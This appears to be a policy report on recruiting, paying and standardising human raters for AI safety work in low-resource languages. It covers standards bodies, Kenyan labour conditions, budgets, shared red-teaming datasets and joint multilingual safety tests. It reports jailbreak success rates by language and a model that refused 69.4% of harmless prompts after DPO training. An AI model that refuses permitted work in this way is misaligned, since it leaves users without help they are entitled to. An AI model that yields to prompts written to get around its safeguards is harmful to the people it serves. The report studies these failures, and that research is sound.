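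The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework and a companion document on generative AI. Both are voluntary, so neither requires a lab to train its raters, test them or hire speakers of a particular language.

### Who writes the standards

China's annotation standard lists 41 drafting organisations, all Chinese. They include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Peking University and the national computer emergency response centre. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and an AI safety centre of the Beijing police also took part, which helps explain why political offences and ordinary harms appear in the same system. DeepSeek helped draft the companion standard.

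In Europe, experts usually join the drafting committee, JTC 21, through their national standards bodies. More than 20 countries are represented, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. The committee's stated purpose is to meet European needs and support "EU legislation, policies, principles, and values". Nigeria and India have no national seat, although a company in either country that sells AI in Europe may have to follow the committee's standards.

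Even Europeans have found the process hard to follow. A contributor to the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, built a public website to track the drafts because people could previously follow them only by getting access to committee meetings or piecing together fragments of minutes. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness. The complainants had questioned the Commission about transparency and the range of experts on the committee (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

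Davenport, who leads the JTC 21 group working on data and bias, has appealed for more contributors on dataset governance, so the shortage of outside participants is not entirely the committee's choice. Drafting takes a lot of unpaid or employer-funded time, and large companies can spare staff more easily than university departments.

ISO is more open on paper, because every national member interested in a subject has the right to a place on the relevant committee. The American standards institute, ANSI, provides the secretariat for SC 42. A country with the right to a place still needs people to fill it. Luxembourg, with fewer than a million inhabitants, has 28 delegates on its national AI committee, which gives them access to both the European and the international work. A country whose few AI specialists already have full teaching loads would struggle to match that. ICH had the same difficulty.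 After it opened its membership, its founding and standing members still supplied most of the experts.

Most countries where people speak low-resource languages are not represented on the Chinese or European committees. This probably affects the content of the standards. A committee whose members work in well-supported languages may never discuss what to do when a project can find only six qualified raters, or when none of them has a secure office. China's standard specifies controlled rooms at central sites, and secure devices and connections for people who work elsewhere. These precautions are reasonable, but a small university may not be able to afford them.

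### How the rules compare with GCP

China's annotation standard is the closest match to GCP because it covers people and procedure in such detail. It requires more than GCP in some respects, but it omits the parts of GCP that let outsiders trust a trial.

| | GCP for trials | China's standard for ratings | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | All sites follow one protocol, and an independent committee approves it | The organiser writes the rules | Outside approval of the rules |
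| Training | Investigators show evidence of suitable training | Raters take a course and an exam, and repeat them | A common test or pass mark |
| Records | Sites keep records that an outsider can check | Organisers record corrections, arbitration and checks | Figures on raters' agreement and languages |
| Audit | Sponsors monitor sites and regulators may inspect them | Clients or outside assessors can use a checklist | A duty to have an outsider check |
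| Protection of people | Patients give informed consent, and staff report harm | Nothing on raters' welfare | Rules on consent and distressing material |
| Mutual recognition | Regulators can accept data from one another's countries | Nothing | Agreement on when to accept foreign ratings |

The lack of approval for the raters' instructions may be the most important of these gaps, because one mistake in them can affect every judgment. If a lab tells raters to prefer answers that sound confident, they may follow that instruction accurately and consistently, and the reward model will learn to favour overconfidence. Reviewers won't catch the problem, since they check the ratings against the same instructions.

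A rater who passes one Chinese company's exam is permitted to work on that company's tasks, but the standard does not oblige any other company to accept the result. A shared exam would let labs hire from a common pool of raters without testing everyone again. It would need a separate version for each language, with questions written by people who know the local harms.

Europe has come closest to mutual recognition by adopting ISO/IEC 5259-4 as a European standard in 2025 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), so companies in many countries can work from the same document on labelling. But no one has to accept ratings made under it, just as GCP did not require China to accept foreign trials without a bridging study.

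Suppose a lab in Accra wants to buy 20,000 Hausa comparisons from a university in Kano. It would need to know what instructions the raters followed, how they scored on questions with known answers, what other languages they speak, and how often they agreed on different kinds of question. It would also want each rater's verdict. A standard could require the seller to include all this in a short file with the data. China's records would include the instructions and much of each item's history, but not necessarily the scores or agreement rates.

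Two labs could agree on such a file without an international treaty, and others could adopt the same format if it proved useful. A small lab that hopes to buy or sell data could gain a good deal, though labs that keep their ratings secret would gain little.

### Whose idea of harm?

A common standard risks imposing its writers' values on other countries. If labs elsewhere adopted China's list of harms along with its procedure, they could end up training models to protect the Communist Party's image. A standard written in Brussels or Washington would contain assumptions about religion, sex, free speech and the proper role of the state that people in northern Nigeria might find just as foreign.

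The usual reply is that a standard can set the procedure and let each country decide what counts as harm. China's standard offers some support for this. The draft contained its list of harms, but the final version refers to the companion standard for it, so another country could, in principle, keep the annotation procedure and substitute its own list.

In practice, it would need to change more than the list. Raters' exams cover Chinese law, a batch of ordinary data is void if it contains "illegal or harmful" information, and the model answers in the appendix cite Chinese statutes. These parts would be fairly easy to rewrite. The arbitrator's role is a deeper problem, because it looks purely procedural but affects the content.

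When raters disagree, an arbitrator gives the final verdict. This works for questions of fact, but if raters split evenly over whether an answer about religious conversion is offensive, a single verdict hides the disagreement and the model learns the arbitrator's view. Whoever appoints the arbitrator then has a great deal of influence over what the model treats as harmful. A standard for many countries would have to let labs record such items as disputed and keep each rater's judgment.

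Leaving the content entirely to each country also has a drawback. A government could order raters to reject every answer that mentions a persecuted minority, and the lab could still truthfully report that its raters were well trained and had a high agreement rate, and that its records were complete. Buyers might then take the certificate as proof that the model was safe.

Good Clinical Practice (GCP) deals with a similar problem by combining local decisions with a few fixed limits. An ethics committee may consider local circumstances when judging a trial, but it can't waive informed consent for a sponsor's convenience. A standard for raters could likewise require every lab to publish its instructions and have an independent local panel review them. It might also include a short list of harms that nearly every country recognises, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Countries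 would agree on such a list much more easily than on political speech, and it would cover some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

An independent panel depends on a country's freedom to appoint one, and a government that censors the press could fill the panel with its own supporters. Even then, publishing the instructions would help, because a lab abroad could read them before deciding whether to use the ratings.

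## Where are skilled raters found, and what would a pool in each language cost?

A lab that follows a good standard still has to find raters. Many countries already have experienced raters, but they often work for foreign companies, and much of that work is in English. A lab that wants ratings in Hausa or Khmer may have to build its pool almost from scratch.

### Raters in lower-income countries

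Reports on this industry usually count "data workers", a group that includes both people who draw boxes around cars in photos and people who compare a chatbot's answers. CBS News names Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela as places where data workers are based. Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) describes a map that links 13 labelling firms with 141 corporate customers and 31 countries with data worker sites. Cunyan Ma, who made the map, does not claim it is complete.

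Headcounts vary greatly by source. Deel, a company that helps employers hire across borders, put the number of "AI trainers" at over 70,000 by the end of 2025. *Teaching AI to think* (Cunningham, 2026) places 58% of them in the United States, 7.2% in India, 4.6% in the Philippines and 1.7% in Kenya. Those shares would mean about 5,000 people in India, 3,200 in the Philippines and 1,200 in Kenya.

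Deel's Kenyan figure is far too low for a national total. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford University project that scores companies on working conditions, found that the outsourcing firm Sama alone had over 3,000 workers in Kenya, plus about 300 in Uganda. Deel's figures seem to miss most people who work for such firms, so they probably overstate the American share.

Sama's lowest salary in Kenya is about $238 a month, or roughly $1.20 an hour for a 45-hour week. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports similar pay from a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, most of them graduates. Men had earned about $200 in the previous month from their main employer or platform, and women about $170. Most earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs, but WageIndicator estimates that only two in ten of the men and none of the women earned enough to cover their living and working costs.

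Freelancers paid by the task can find it hard to predict their earnings. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms for five to 25 cents a task. Cunningham gives a rate of $15 an hour for data annotators in the Philippines, but that figure comes from Deel's own hiring records. WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya* notes that little empirical data exists on what these workers earn.

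Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the AI Now Institute in an interview that companies come to Kenya because it has many young graduates who speak good English and have internet access but no jobs. Fairwork lists Meta, Microsoft, NASA, Sony and Walmart among Sama's clients, none of them Kenyan. A rater in Nairobi who speaks Swahili and Kikuyu at home may therefore spend the working day on English.

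These people would be useful to a lab that wants ratings in Swahili, because they already know how to follow long instructions and keep their judgments consistent. The lab would still have to test their Swahili, since someone who studied and worked in English may not read Swahili quickly or know its slang.

### The professional tier

Rates for specialists are far higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

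The job board AITraining.jobs listed 4,968 openings on 5 December 2026, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*). Only 18% were open to applicants worldwide. The same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median of $90 for red-teaming and safety work open to Americans.

Some of these jobs pay for language skills. A Mercor advertisement on AITraining.jobs, *Bilingual German Generalist Expert*, offered $48 to $52 an hour to write and classify German prompts that test how models handle sensitive topics. Dawn found Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI, advertising $30 to $50 for specialists, including Malay speakers. At $50 an hour, the German tester would earn Sama's monthly minimum in less than five hours.

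Advertised rates are a poor guide to annual income, though. Mercor recruits professionals for AI labs, and its engineers Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) report in *When you go from $2 million a month to $2 million* that it pays more than 30,000 weekly active contractors a total of over $2 million a day. That averages about $470 a week each, or about nine hours' work at $50 an hour. Another advertisement, Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, says that projects can end early. It also asks for a degree from a "prestigious institution" and a Mac, which rules out many capable people in Kano before anyone tests their judgment. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes even the best-paid workers in this tier as expendable.

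### China's annotation industry

China is building a domestic data annotation industry to supply its own AI labs. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to accelerate high-quality development of its data annotation sector* (2025) reports that the government wants the sector to grow by more than 20% a year on average until 2027 and plans more professional training for annotators. A Chinese research firm valued the market at 4.33 billion yuan in 2021 and expects it to reach 20.43 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion, in 2029. These totals cover images, audio and video as well as text.

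The same article quotes the head of an annotation company, who claims that the industry is short of nearly 30 million people. This can't be right if these are paid jobs and the market is anything like the forecast size. If the entire 2029 market were spent on wages for 30 million people, each would receive about 680 yuan ($93) a year. China may well have a shortage of skilled annotators, but this figure is not a reliable estimate of its size.

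### How working conditions affect the ratings

Data workers often do part of the job without pay. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, found that 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Sama's workers told Fairwork that they could go unpaid for correcting tasks and for attending meetings and even wellness sessions. A rater who has to redo rejected work without pay has a reason to give the answer a reviewer expects, even if it is wrong.

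Raters also often lack training and time. In the American survey, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those with a target time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. Suppose a careful rater is right 85% of the time, but a tight deadline forces them to guess on one comparison in three. Their accuracy then falls to about 73%, and the lab may not notice if it measures only speed.

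Sometimes grading rules stop raters from reporting what they know. *The disciplinary soul of AI* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a project in Bangladesh in which six Bangla speakers, three Hindu and three Muslim, scored more than 4,000 posts about religion for toxicity on a scale of one to ten. One post said that the hijab and peace don't go together and that one of them must be banned. The rules suggested a score of two or three because the post didn't threaten anyone by name. One annotator recognised it as the kind of sentence that had preceded real violence, but had no way to record that on the form.

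The project had found people with local knowledge, which is the hardest part, but lost much of the benefit by using a bad form. A comment box would have cost almost nothing, though raters also need to feel safe using it. Most of Ahmed's annotators were students from poor families, and a recruiter walked between their desks. Sama workers told Fairwork they feared losing their contracts if they complained. Raters in that position are unlikely to tell a client that its instructions are wrong.

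Safety work also requires people to read the material that a model should refuse to produce. American lawsuits against Scale AI allege that workers had to talk to a chatbot about how to poison or murder someone, according to Dawn. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), a Kenyan who labelled pornography for eight hours a day describes insomnia and damage to his marriage. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* reports severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress in 81% of 144 clinically assessed Sama content moderators. They may not be typical of all moderators, and Sama left content moderation in 2023. But red-teaming can involve similar material, and a lab that burns out its raters will keep losing experienced ones.

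Work can also end abruptly. In February 2026, Sama workers told Swedish newspapers that they had seen people undressing and having sex in footage from Meta's smart glasses. Meta then ended its contract with Sama, which on 16 April gave 1,108 workers six days' notice. That was over a third of its Kenyan staff, if it still employed about 3,000 people there. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that most of them worked on the Meta contract. Some clinics similarly lost their trained staff when a contract research firm left.

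Even workers who keep their jobs can spend weeks on "the bench", waiting without pay for another contract. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* points out that staying on call makes it hard to take other work.

The evidence about raters' working conditions is stronger than the evidence about the quality of their work, but it has limits. Fairwork interviewed 32 people and did not aim for a representative sample, and WageIndicator's survey took place during the layoffs. None of these studies compared the accuracy of well-treated and badly treated raters. An AI lab could test this fairly cheaply by giving two groups the same pay and the same questions with known answers, but different time limits.

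### Rater organisations and the companies' replies

Kenyan workers have begun to organise. Mathenge's *Data Workers Organizing* records the founding of the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. Ten experienced trainers founded the Data Labelers Association in early 2025, according to The Gig Work Podcast. It had about 800 members that October and 1,100 by June 2026. It wants better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. The Standard (2026) reports that the association joined other Kenyan groups in calling for an international convention on platform work.

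The association has been drafting a code of conduct with Kenyan ministries, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. The code covers fair pay, sick leave and maternity leave. China's annotation standard has no rules on raters' welfare, so a code written by raters could supply them for any international standard.

Some companies have responded. CloudFactory, an outsourcing firm, now offers contracts of three or six months on new projects, which are still short but which the association can cite as an improvement. Scale AI told AFP, the news agency that wrote Dawn's article, that it warns workers about sensitive content, lets them stop a task at any time and provides a support hotline. It also said its hourly rates are at least the local minimum wage. Meta said Sama had failed to meet its standards, while Sama said nobody had told it of any failure.

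Outside pressure from Fairwork led Sama to change some practices, but not to open itself to full inspection. In 2023 Fairwork at first gave the company no points out of ten, then five after it made 24 changes and commitments. In 2025 the score fell to three, partly because Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of them. During that second assessment Sama made or promised another 22 changes, such as counting meetings and corrections as paid time, but it did not let Fairwork visit its sites or survey the whole workforce. AI labs that buy ratings could require such access in their contracts.

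### An illustrative budget for 30 languages

Suppose that a lab, or a group of labs, wants 20,000 preference comparisons in each of 30 languages. Three raters judge every comparison, and each judgment takes three minutes. The number of hours is

30 × 20,000 × 3 × 3 ÷ 60 = 90,000

The ratings would cost $900,000 at $10 an hour and $4.5 million at $50 an hour. The lower rate is about eight times the hourly equivalent of Sama's minimum, but a lab that hired through an outsourcing firm would also pay for the firm's managers, offices and profit. The higher rate matches the job board's median.

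If a full-time rater works 1,500 hours a year, the job needs 60 people, or two per language. Two people can't give three independent judgments, however, and a pool that small would collapse if one of them left. The budget below therefore assumes 12 part-time raters per language, or 360 in all. Every figure in it apart from the pay rates is an assumption:

| Task | Assumption | Hours | At $10 an hour | At $50 an hour |
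|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Three judgments per comparison, three minutes each | 90,000 | $900,000 | $4,500,000 |
| Recruiting | Three candidates per place, two paid hours of tests each | 2,160 | $21,600 | $108,000 |
| Training | 40 paid hours per rater | 14,400 | $144,000 | $720,000 |
| Review | One comparison in ten, six minutes each | 6,000 | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Coordination | One half-time coordinator per language | 22,500 | $225,000 | $1,125,000 |
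| Total | | 135,060 | $1,350,600 | $6,753,000 |

Each language would cost about $45,000 at the lower rate and $225,000 at the higher one. Coordinators may cost more than raters, since HireArt (2025), a staffing firm, found average pay of about $47 to $62 an hour for AI project managers. If coordinators earned $50 an hour and everyone else earned $10, the lower total would rise to about $2.25 million. The budget excludes software, equipment, taxes and any outsourcing firm's fee.

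The estimate depends most on the assumption that each judgment takes three minutes. At that pace a rater would make 160 judgments in an eight-hour day, which is fast. At 100 a day, the rating alone would take 144,000 hours. If the answers were long or technical and each judgment took ten minutes, it would take 300,000 hours and cost between $3 million and $15 million. A lab should time a few dozen judgments in each language before it sets a budget.

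### Is money or people the tighter limit?

The cost is trivial for a leading lab. Even the higher total is less than Mercor pays its contractors in four days. The cost matters much more to a university in Kano, but $45,000 for one language is still less than a tenth of what the Malaria Clinical Trials Alliance spent, on average, on buildings and equipment for each trial centre.

The number of willing workers isn't the main limit in large languages either. WageIndicator describes a Kenyan market so crowded that work has become hard to find, but a learning designer whom Cunningham interviewed struggles to hire AI trainers for professional courses. Workers are plentiful for general tasks in English but scarce for tasks that need unusual knowledge, and judging local harms in a low-resource language is closer to the second kind.

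Keeping good raters may be harder than finding them. In the budget above, each of the 12 raters in a language gets about 290 hours of training and rating, or seven weeks of full-time work. Then the work stops until the lab changes its model and needs new comparisons. By then some will have found other jobs, and the lab will have to recruit and train their replacements.

A retainer of ten paid hours a month for all 360 raters would add $432,000 a year at the lower rate and $2.16 million at the higher one. The raters could use those hours to check an AI judge or look for new harms, which would keep them in practice. Without a retainer, benched raters lose income and the lab later loses their experience.

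### Languages with few readers, and languages with many dialects

The smallest languages may not have enough qualified people at any price. The next table applies the same steps to three imaginary languages. The percentages are invented, and real ones would vary by place.

| | 100 million speakers | 1 million speakers | 50,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults (half) | 50 million | 500,000 | 25,000 |
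| Read the language easily (40%) | 20 million | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Have reliable internet (30%) | 6 million | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| Apply for the work (one in 200) | 30,000 | 300 | 15 |
| Pass the test (one in three) | 10,000 | 100 | 5 |

People who read easily are more likely to be online, so the true numbers are probably somewhat higher. A language the size of Hausa could have enough raters to fill a pool of 12 many times over, but the smallest language would still have too few.

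A lab can widen the search at several of these steps. It could advertise through teachers, clinics and local radio instead of an English website, and pay for a room with computers and a good connection. It could also play answers aloud for people who speak the language but rarely read it. But at 150 words a minute, two answers of 200 words each take two minutes and 40 seconds to play, which leaves 20 seconds of the budgeted three minutes for a decision.

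A small pool has problems that money doesn't solve. Five raters from one town may be related or share an employer, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. They may also hesitate to give an honest opinion on sex, religion or a local politician if the others can guess who gave it. In a language with so few raters, the lab might do better to drop the 20,000 comparisons and pay the five people to look for dangerous answers.

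Dialects make even a large language harder to cover. Hausa speakers in Nigeria borrow words from English, while those in Niger borrow from French, so a rater from one country can miss an insult from the other. If a language had three main dialects and the lab wanted three raters from each for every comparison, instead of three in total, the rating cost would triple. If the lab collected nine ratings only for the tenth of comparisons that depend on local usage, and three for the rest, it would need 72,000 ratings instead of 60,000, or 20% more.

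When people code-mix, switching languages within a conversation or sentence, raters need to know both languages well. A lab that recruits only such raters in northern Nigeria will probably get a young, urban and educated pool. These raters would be good at judging how students in Kano write to a chatbot, but might know less about what a farmer would ask it or which answers the farmer would believe. So the lab also needs some raters who speak mainly Hausa. It should record which languages each rater uses so that it can assign suitable conversations.

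## What data, tools and testing can AI labs share?

A small lab that can't keep raters for every language and dialect can use some of what others have shared. Volunteers and companies have published collections of human feedback that anyone can download. Regional projects offer models and safety filters, and government institutes have jointly tested models in ten languages. Most of these resources help a lab make its model more useful or check it after training. Safety judgments by native speakers of low-resource languages are much scarcer.

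### Public collections of human feedback

Volunteers built OpenAssistant in 2023, when very little human feedback on chatbots was public. In 2024 a team led from Oxford released PRISM, and the Canadian AI company Cohere released a red-teaming set from Aya, its multilingual research project. Two more collections followed in 2025: HelpSteer3 from the chipmaker NVIDIA and Community Alignment from Meta.

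| Collection | Who took part | Languages | Contents | Main subject | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 volunteers | 35 | 161,443 messages with 461,292 ratings | General conversation | Apache 2.0 |
| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants from 75 countries | Mostly English | 8,011 conversations with 21 models | Values and controversial topics | CC BY for participants' text, non-commercial for models' answers |
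| Aya red-teaming | Paid native speakers | 8 | 7,419 harmful prompts | Safety | Apache 2.0 |
| HelpSteer3 | Paid specialists | English and 13 others | Over 40,000 comparisons | General helpfulness | CC BY 4.0 |
| Community Alignment | Over 3,000 people in five countries | 5 | Nearly 200,000 comparisons | Differences in values | CC BY 4.0 |

OpenAssistant covers the most languages, but about 71% of its messages are in English or Spanish. The Apache and CC BY licences allow commercial use. Companies can't use the models' answers in PRISM commercially, so the ratings of those answers are much less useful to them.

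Community Alignment addresses the narrow range of answers that raters can choose from in most shared comparisons. Meta's researchers found that people's preferences vary more than leading models' answers do. If both answers to a question about caring for elderly parents assume that independence matters most, a rater who puts family duty first has no way to show it. The researchers therefore had a model write answers that reflected different values.

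The Aya set is the only one of the five devoted to safety. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) describe paying native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write roughly 900 harmful prompts per language. The writers translated each prompt into English and marked the harm as global or local. One local example in Filipino asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, shouldn't receive an education. Someone who had never heard of the Badjao might miss the prejudice in the question.

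Local harms make up 49% of the Filipino prompts but 19% of the Arabic ones. The difference probably depends as much on who wrote the prompts as on the two languages. The set contains no answers or comparisons, so a lab still has to produce answers and have someone judge them.

Aya's volunteers also wrote or edited about 204,000 prompts with answers in 65 languages, including Hausa. A lab can train a model to imitate these answers, but the data doesn't show which of two answers is safer.

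### How much reused data improves safety

Aakanksha and colleagues tested how much a small amount of human work could achieve. They took 100 harmful prompts per language from their own collection, half global and half local, and had a Cohere model write variations on them. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. This produced 5,457 safety examples, which they mixed with 30,000 general ones to train an 8-billion-parameter Aya model.

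Harmful answers fell by 54.7% on average after imitation training followed by DPO, and by at least 37% in every language. The trained model's general answers also beat the original model's 71% of the time. Training only on local harms cut global harms by 77.8%, 11.6 points more than training on global harms did. A lab that pays for prompts about local harms may therefore also get protection against global ones.

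The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, which probably made the results look better. GPT-4 also chose the training answers and scored the harmful ones, although people checked its scoring. The experiment covered only six of the eight languages, because the Aya model did not support Serbian or Filipino. A lab gets little use from shared data in a language its base model can't handle.

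The Singlish project in Singapore is a second test, because Lim and colleagues reused forum posts that other researchers had collected and labelled. Their best model became less toxic outside Singlish too. On an English test about 13 minority groups, its toxic answers fell from 19.5% to 5.9%.

A lab that downloads a red-teaming set and trains on nothing else can expect a model that refuses far too many harmless prompts. DPO needs paired answers, and the team had them only for harmful prompts. The model trained with DPO alone refused 69.4% of harmless prompts. When the team first trained the model to imitate good answers, it still refused 24.0% of them after DPO. The team's best version avoided the problem by also learning from harmless prompts throughout training.

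Neither experiment shows how quickly the data loses its value. A lab could measure this by training one copy of its model on an old set of comparisons and another on fresh comparisons for the same prompts, then giving both the same safety test.

### Southeast Asia

Singapore has invested the most public money in the region. In December 2023 its government announced a S$70 million programme to develop regional language models, based on AI Singapore's open SEA-LION family. The version that Lim and colleagues started from had no specific safety training, so a lab that adopts a regional model may get better performance in Malay or Thai but no safeguards.

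Filters can supply part of what is missing, because a lab can add one to any chatbot without retraining it. LionGuard 2, a filter from Singapore's government technology agency, covers English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. It checks for harms specific to Singapore, and its training data includes mixed-language Singlish. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, it did better than commercial moderation services across 17 tests.

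*SEALGuard* (Shan and Yang, 2025) describes a filter built at two Australian universities for English and nine Southeast Asian languages. In the paper's tests, Meta's filter, Llama Guard, caught 59% of unsafe prompts in English, 50% of unsafe prompts across the region's languages, and 41% of those written to get around safeguards. OpenAI's moderation service caught 60%, 29% and 22% respectively, while SEALGuard caught 97%.

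The method is cheap enough for a university to copy. Instead of retraining the whole of an existing regional model, the team froze its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and trained a small correction:

W(new) = W(original) + A × B

W is one of the model's large tables of weights, and A and B are two narrow tables whose product is a correction the same size as W. If W has 3,584 rows and columns, it holds about 12.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, A and B together hold about 115,000, less than 1% as many. This training raised the model's F1 score, which combines how much harmful text it catches with how well it avoids false alarms, from 26 to 98 out of 100.

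That score probably overstates how well the filter works, because SEALGuard was trained on the same collection that the team used to test it. The collection has 266,444 prompts, but there are almost exactly nine times as many safe and unsafe prompts as originals, so most seem to be the same prompts in different languages. The result shows that the filter can recognise a familiar danger in Lao, but it is much weaker evidence that the filter would catch dangers that only a Lao speaker would think of. Still, the team released both the filter and the prompts, so a lab in Vientiane could add its own prompts.

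### Africa

Much of the African work is done through Masakhane, a network of researchers who build language technology for African languages. Its AfriHate dataset, released in 2025, contains social media posts in 15 African languages that native speakers labelled for hate speech and abuse. A lab could use it to train a filter or to find insults that English test sets lack.

Funding comes mainly from foreign donors and technology companies. Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* reports that a group of development funders made the pledge around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Microsoft, together with the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Masakhane's languages hub, has since awarded money and computing power to African teams. One award supports a health project that works with communities.

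African governments have also started to pool resources. In July 2026, Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo joined with GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, and four African companies to share datasets and expertise, according to Tech.africa's *Five African governments back African-language AI push* (2026). The plan could give a lab in Lomé access to speakers and data in Abuja, though agreeing on who may use the data is much harder than announcing a partnership.

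### India

India has gone furthest in collecting language data on a large scale. AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, began its current phase in 2022 with a grant of 360 million rupees (about $4.5 million) from Nilekani Philanthropies. It has released open translation software for all 22 languages listed in India's constitution. The government's Bhashini programme has used more than 200 field workers to collect language data, according to Digital Watch's *How Multilingual AI Bridges the Gap to Inclusive Access*. Google is funding a separate effort to record over 150,000 hours of speech from across all of India's districts.

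Most of this work improves translation and speech recognition. That helps with safety, because a model has to interpret a question correctly to answer or refuse it appropriately. But the work doesn't provide the human judgments that feedback-based safety methods need.

*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Samiksha project built tests of AI answers to health questions with community health workers, who know what words patients use and how long an answer they want. A translated American test might barely mention tuberculosis, which is common in India.

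In 2023, Karya, a non-profit data company in Bengaluru, was paying rural workers at least $5 an hour to record and label data, plus a royalty whenever it resold their work. The royalty lets workers gain when more labs reuse the data, whereas under an ordinary contract each reuse means less paid work for them.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The governments that run AI safety institutes began cooperating formally in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

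Every member except the United States took part in the network's multilingual test, which began in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts per language in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, copyright, violent crime, other crime and attempts to get around safeguards. A third model evaluated each answer, and people who knew the language then checked its evaluations.

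One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Both did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Attempts to get around the safeguards were the most likely to produce unacceptable answers. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of these attempts acceptably. Japanese and Korean have plenty of digital text, so a shortage of it can't fully explain the weak results.

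People caught many mistakes by the AI judge, whose verdicts differed from theirs 18.9% of the time in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In most of these disagreements, the model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway. One user, for example, had a lock of hair from a named man and asked about testing its DNA. The model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a professional. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reader rejected it because the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

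The human checks had weaknesses too. In most languages, only a few people checked the answers, and they sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Canada's institute also found that it had translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not work as a test, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired.

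A lab can reuse the prompts, the instructions for readers and the testing software, all of which are public. It can't use the results to choose a model, because the report doesn't reveal which model got which score. Both models also date from 2024.

The network's third and latest joint exercise moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside evaluators. UK AISI's outline of the guide includes choosing tests, keeping settings comparable and recording results, but not how to find or train readers in each language.

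Singapore also runs contests with participants from outside government. In an earlier one, over 350 participants from nine Asian countries got models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. In the 2026 contest, participants from 14 countries looked for leaks of private data. The results showed inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

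### What companies promised in New Delhi

India's AI summit produced a company commitment on multilingual testing. It is one of the two voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced on 19 February 2026, and it covers how well AI systems work across languages, cultures and real uses. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian lab Sarvam AI among the companies involved. Bhatia and colleagues call the commitments an essential first step but warn that testing could become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish their results and allow independent tests.

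Since then, the Frontier Model Forum, which several leading AI labs set up, has published advice on testing in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief on weapons and cyberattacks. The brief cites the commitments and acknowledges that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and then only in a few well-resourced ones. It recommends checking AI judges separately in each language and reporting results by language, type of harm and level of disagreement between raters. A lab that followed this advice would publish much of what a buyer in Lagos needs, but the brief contains no company's results.

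In September 2026, the Gates Foundation brought together 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, in a broader pledge to let 3.4 billion more people use AI in their own languages within five years. *Five-year goal to help 3bn people use AI in their own language* (Gibson, 2026) lists four areas of work: open data, honest measurement of progress, tools that any developer can use, and reaching people safely, which refers to privacy, consent and control over data. The list doesn't mention preference comparisons or red-teaming, though the money could pay for both.

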